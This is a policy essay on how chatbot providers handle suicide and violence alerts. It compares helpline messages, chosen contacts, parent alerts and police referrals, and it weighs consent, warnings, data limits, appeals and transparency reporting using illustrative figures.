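Suppose help in the chat does 10 units of good when an alert is correct and 0.1 units of harm when it is wrong, and adding a notice raises these to 14 and 1. Chat help with a notice is then better than doing nothing if more than about 7% of alerts are correct, but better than chat help alone only if more than about 18% are. In the example of 800 million users, 12% of alerts were correct before human review and about 55% afterwards. A company that compared sending a notice only with doing nothing could therefore skip the review and still believe it was doing good, even though chat help alone would do more.

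These values are invented, and the true ones will differ between people. If Ana never answers the assistant, help in the chat does little for her and the notice adds more. But the comparison rightly requires the provider to justify its choice. The provider should have to explain what telling someone would add and, if it wants to call the police, why a crisis team or a chosen contact would not be enough.

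Publishing the threshold could help dangerous people stay just below it. To address this, Cheon and colleagues say companies should disclose the facts that decide a referral, but not the detection algorithm. A user would know that preparations for an attack matter, but not which phrases the software picks up. This answer is mostly right. Someone planning violence already has reason to be careful, since the arrests have been in the news, and under the exception for concrete preparations he could not avoid a referral just by leaving out the date.

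Some people will still learn enough from a published threshold to avoid detection. A careful attacker could also keep his plans off the chatbot, whether or not the threshold is published. Clear criteria most help the people who would never meet them, because they can talk about anger or despair without wondering whether the police will come.

In suicide cases, explaining the threshold for an alert may encourage disclosure as well as evasion. If Ana learns that her sister will be notified only when Ana's life may be in danger, she may avoid saying that it is. But she may also feel free to mention her sleepless nights, which she would have kept to herself if any sign of distress might lead to a call. A company could test which effect is larger by giving some users a precise explanation of the threshold and others a vague one, then comparing what they disclose.

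### Agreement before a crisis

Advance consent prevents a company from choosing the wrong person to tell. Its main drawback is that people who need it may not sign up. CHILD USA, writing about OpenAI's parental controls, asks whether voluntary dashboards reduce foreseeable risks to children or only create an appearance of diligence. It notes that the controls are opt-in, detect problems imperfectly and are easy to get around. Being opt-in and having imperfect detection are also problems for a feature for adults like Trusted Contact.

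A provider could get more users to name a contact by asking every adult once whether they want to. Suppose that 2% of the 1.2 million users in the earlier example would find the setting themselves, and 20% would agree if asked. These percentages are invented, but they would give 24,000 users a contact who could be notified in the first case and 240,000 in the second. Most users would have no contact in either case. The company should accept a refusal without asking again every week, because consent obtained by nagging is poor evidence of what someone wants.

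An exception for children requires the provider to know which users are children. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) opposes age checks for all users and recommends that device operating systems offer an opt-in "trustworthy child flag" for user accounts. A provider could then apply protections for children without collecting every adult's identity document. But the flag would miss children whose parents never set it, and some of those parents may also be the least likely to notice that a child is suicidal.

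Opt-in schemes therefore need a fallback for people who have named nobody. Help in the chat can be enough for nearly all of them. For the rest, a good model is the rule for 988 counsellors, which allows emergency help without consent only as a last resort. Cheon and colleagues recommend referring risks of self-harm to crisis support or emergency services instead of the police. A company may be unable to avoid the police in a town where only they respond at night, so before sending anyone, it should ask the local emergency service who will go.

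### Warning the user

A warning like Trusted Contact's gives Ana a chance to correct a mistake or call her sister first, but she may close the app or act sooner. Nobody has measured how often either happens, so a provider that warns users should record whether they keep talking afterward and whether reviewers later find evidence of greater danger.

The case against a warning is much stronger when the user has threatened someone else. A user who learns that the police are coming might run, destroy evidence or attack early. Cheon and colleagues would tell the user once the risk has passed, because an earlier warning could defeat the purpose of the referral. HIPAA, the American health privacy rule, already lets patients ask for a list of certain disclosures, including those made to avert a serious threat, but patients won't think to ask unless they suspect a disclosure.

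A rule that users be told "once the risk has passed" needs a deadline, or a cautious company could wait forever. A provider might have to tell the user within 90 days unless the police or a court gave a reason for more delay. The notice should state what the company sent, to whom and why. Because the notice may upset someone who never knew about the referral, or anger a person who is still dangerous, the reviewer should be able to ask for an extension. But without notice, a wrongly reported user may find out only when an old police record appears in a background check.

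Companies already give users much of this information when they enforce their own rules. OpenAI says most enforcement actions, including bans for violence, take place directly between the company and the user, "making clear they have crossed a line". A user the company bans therefore learns more about its judgement than one it reports without a ban, although being reported may affect a user's life far more.

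### How much to pass on

A notice to Ana's sister can leave out the transcript. The police need more information, but they don't need a year of chats to find out whether someone is safe tonight.

A case in Brazil shows the danger of sending authorities too little information. Rijo describes a 36-year-old farmer accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI gave information to the FBI, which passed it to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. OpenAI cites the case to support its view that referrals disrupt violent plots.

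The man's lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the investigators lacked context that might make his words look worse or better, such as a reply that treated the exchange as fiction or one that encouraged him. OpenAI would also have a reason to withhold replies that reflected badly on its product.

How much information the company discloses should therefore depend on what the recipient has to decide. An officer going to a house needs the person's name and location, the words that caused concern, enough of the surrounding exchange to understand them, and any sign of a weapon. A court deciding whether to jail someone needs the full exchange, including the assistant's replies. The company can preserve a complete copy and release it under a court order, with access for the defence. The company would then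 keep more data for longer, but only about the few people it has reported.

### Using the data for something else

A ban on secondary use would stop a company from using crisis conversations for advertising, sales or product research. It would have prohibited Crisis Text Line's arrangement with Loris. The ban should also cover a company's conclusion that someone is at risk, since a list of people who may be suicidal is sensitive even without their messages.

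Developers would lose useful training data, so their detectors would make more mistakes. An exception for measuring errors would reduce this problem, because a company can't find out how often its detector is wrong without looking at past cases. The company could also ask users, well after the crisis, for permission to train on their conversations. Users who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the detector might work less well for people who distrust the company.

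Police and prosecutors are harder to restrict, because a company that promises not to reuse a message still cannot stop a prosecutor from charging the person who wrote it. Cheon and colleagues propose that the state control when a referred conversation can be used to punish someone for the conversation itself. They point to an American law that bars using substance use disorder treatment records against the patient in criminal proceedings without consent or a court order.

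Such a law would have mattered to the Florida woman who called her use of Claude a diary, because prosecutors charged her over the threats themselves, which the company had reported to prevent harm. The law would not have to protect someone who used a chatbot while carrying out an attack, because the state could still prosecute the attack. Police could also still visit the person, talk to them and investigate the danger. But they could not always use a threat charge to hold someone they still feared, so they would need other evidence or a mental-health procedure with its own safeguards.

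### Deleting flags that nobody confirms

False flags accumulate even when they are rare. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of users each week, at random. About 4% of users who were never at risk would have at least one false flag after four weeks, and about 41% (1 − 0.99⁵²) would after a year. In practice, the same people would set off the detector repeatedly, so fewer would have a flag but some would have many. A reviewer who sees a dozen old flags on one user may take them as evidence of danger when they were all triggered by dark jokes.

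Deletion prevents this, but it also removes context. If a reviewer decides in March that Ana's remark about sleep is harmless and deletes the flag, a different reviewer won't know about it in April. A sensible rule would treat dismissed flags differently from unresolved ones. The company could delete a dismissed flag at once, keeping only an anonymous count of such flags. It could keep an unresolved flag for a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, and then delete it unless something new had happened.

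The rule would not have erased the warning about the Tumbler Ridge attacker, because OpenAI's reviewers had confirmed the flag and banned her account for breaking the company's rules. Providers need to keep a small file on banned users to stop them from returning, but that need does not justify keeping notes on everyone the detector misread.

### Appeals and expiry dates

An appeal cannot undo a police visit, but it can repair some of the damage if the company corrects its records, restores the account and tells the police in writing that it made a mistake. The father whom Google reported for photographs of his son's infection could not get his account back even with a police report clearing him. A fair procedure would require the company to reopen a case when independent evidence contradicts the original decision, and to assign the review to someone who had no part in that decision.

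Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* recommends a clear way for users to report harmful responses, deadlines for handling complaints, and human review of high-risk complaints. Users could appeal false alerts through the same system. Appeals take staff time, and some guilty users will lie. They also require another person to read the conversation, so a user who cares most about privacy may choose not to appeal. The company should therefore not treat the absence of an appeal as proof that the alert was correct.

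Expiry dates can limit a single record, a person's consent or the whole programme. The company might ask Ana once a year to confirm her sister as a contact, in case they have quarrelled or her sister's phone number has changed. If Ana does not reply, the company should keep the arrangement for a short grace period, since she may be silent because of depression.

An end date makes a monitoring programme's supporters produce evidence that it works. Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026) counts around 100 chatbot bills introduced in American legislatures that year, of which 16 became law. Lawmakers could attach an end date to any detection duty in such laws and renew it only if operators showed that it helped. A useful programme could still lapse because politicians can't agree, as the EU's permission to scan for child abuse did. Four companies kept scanning after that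 permission lapsed, so an end date also needs an enforceable consequence. Requiring companies to keep offering help in the chat after a duty expires would be safer than ending all support.

### What a provider should publish

The EU could debate error rates before renewing its derogation because the law had required companies to report some figures. In testimony on Canadian policy, Stanford SPIRALS (2026) urged requiring AI companies to report their performance evaluations and safety protocols, including how they refer people in a mental-health crisis. A written referral process is a start, but it does not show how often the process works.

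OpenAI's transparency page lists 620 government requests for data other than content and 146 requests for content in the first half of 2026, along with emergency requests and child-safety reports. It does not give the number of users OpenAI referred to the police on its own initiative, although the company told Canada's government in February that its work would include transparency about its reporting to law enforcement.

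OpenAI reported the more than 200 referrals separately, in its October post about violence. It made those referrals in a single quarter, while governments made 28 emergency requests in the previous half-year. If these periods are at all typical, OpenAI starts far more disclosures than governments request, and its transparency page leaves out most emergency disclosures.

Rijo notes that the October post did not break the referrals down by country or agency, or give the number that led to arrests or charges. OpenAI promises "relevant data" and anonymised examples in its Community Safety Report but has not listed the measures it will include. Examples can show readers what a dangerous conversation looks like, but they are no substitute for totals because the company chooses which examples to publish.

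A useful report would follow cases from the detector to their outcome:

| Figure | What the provider should count |
|---|---|
| Flags | People and conversations flagged, separately for self-harm and threats to others |
| Reviews | Flags dismissed, approved and unresolved, with the time each review took |
| Notifications | Notices sent to chosen contacts and to parents, and how many users received a warning first |
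| Referrals | Reports to police and to other emergency services, by country |
| Share confirmed | Cases in which the recipient found the danger that the alert described |
| Outcomes | Voluntary help, hospital stays, arrests, injuries, and cases with no further action |
| Errors by group | False and missed alerts by language, age group and, where volunteers provide the data, race and disability |

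A provider can easily manipulate the share of its referrals that are confirmed by leaving out cases with no reported outcome. Suppose it makes 200 referrals, and the police find a real danger in 60, find none in 100, and never report back on 40. If the provider leaves out those 40, it can claim that 37.5% of its referrals were correct, though the true figure could be anywhere from 30% to 50%. Its report should give that range and state the definition of "real danger" that was set before anyone knew the results.

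Small differences in error rates between groups can have large effects. Suppose a detector has a specificity of 99.9% in English and 99% in another language. At the base rate in the earlier example and the same sensitivity, 57% of alerts about English speakers would be correct, compared with 12% of alerts about speakers of the other language. Providers will often not know a user's race or disability, and they should not infer either just to report error rates by group. They could ask volunteers for this information, and withhold figures for groups so small that readers might identify someone.

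Missed cases are harder to count than false alerts. In the same example, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged users would contain only one or two people with explicit signs of suicidal planning, so reviewers would have to read a very large number of harmless conversations to measure the detector's sensitivity. They could read fewer by sampling heavily from conversations that scored just below the threshold, then adjusting the results to represent everyone. This still requires reading private messages, so the provider should sample only people who have agreed to it and publish the sample's size.

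Reporting has costs for small companies. A California Assembly analysis of a bill on children's chatbots records the American Innovators Network's objection that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on startups. A company that only shows crisis line numbers could reasonably publish much less than one that contacts parents or police. But a startup that cannot afford to find out what happened after its referrals should think hard before making them on a large scale.

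### One message through four designs

Suppose Ana has written only this: "Honestly, I don't want to be here any more."

With a helpline design, the assistant asks whether she means the flat or is thinking about suicide, and gives her the number of a crisis line. If she means the flat, she explains and goes back to her letter. If she wants to die, she may call or she may close the app, and in either case the company has told nobody. Calling a helpline can still lead to force, since 988 sometimes sends emergency services without the caller's consent. The assistant should mention this if she asks what happens when she calls.

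By choosing her sister as a contact, Ana has agreed that her sister may be notified. The company warns Ana before anyone reviews the case, and the reviewer may dismiss it. If her sister receives a brief notice, she can phone Ana. If the notice was a mistake, Ana has an awkward conversation with someone she trusts. If Ana does want to die, her sister has a chance to help, which she would not have had if Ana had only been shown a phone number. But this design doesn't help Ana if she never named a contact.

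Suppose Ana is 15 and her mother receives an alert under a rule like Meta's, which sends alerts even when a case is ambiguous. The alert may tell her mother in time that Ana is suicidal, but her mother may also be the reason Ana wants to leave. The company knows which adult supervises the account, but it may not know whether that adult is safe to tell.

In the last design, Ana is an adult and the company reports her to the police. Officers may reach her when nobody else can, but they have only one ambiguous sentence to go on, and the visit may frighten her or end in a hospital stay she does not need. On this evidence alone, asking her what she meant is better than reporting her.

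The table assumes that each design works as described and that the provider adds whatever limits the design can accommodate.

| Limit | Helpline message | Chosen contact | Parent alert | Police referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help in the chat first | Yes | Yes, if the assistant asks | Yes, if the assistant asks | No, on this message alone |
| Evidence matched to force | Yes | Only after review | Doubtful in ambiguous cases | No |
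| Advance consent | Not needed | Yes | Limited, for a child | No |
| Warning to the user | The reply is visible to her | Yes | Possible, with an exception if unsafe | Possible, but it may provoke flight |
| Minimal content | Nothing sent | Yes | Yes | Partly, since police need context |
| No secondary use | Company can comply | Company can comply | Parent may use it for discipline | Needs a law to bind the state |
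| Deletion of unconfirmed flags | Yes | Company's copy only | Company's copy only | Company's copy only |
| Appeal | She can explain in the chat | Before or after the notice | Usually after the alert | After the visit |
| Expiry | Delete any note promptly | Renew the choice yearly | End it when she becomes an adult | End the programme unless renewed |

The helpline message fits the limits best because most of them concern disclosure, and it discloses nothing. That is an advantage only while the chat can help. If Ana next wrote that she had already begun an attempt and was alone, asking again what she meant would waste time. On that evidence, the company would be justified in calling an ambulance, even without her consent, and giving the crew her location and the few facts they needed. It should tell her that help is coming and keep the conversation open until someone arrives.
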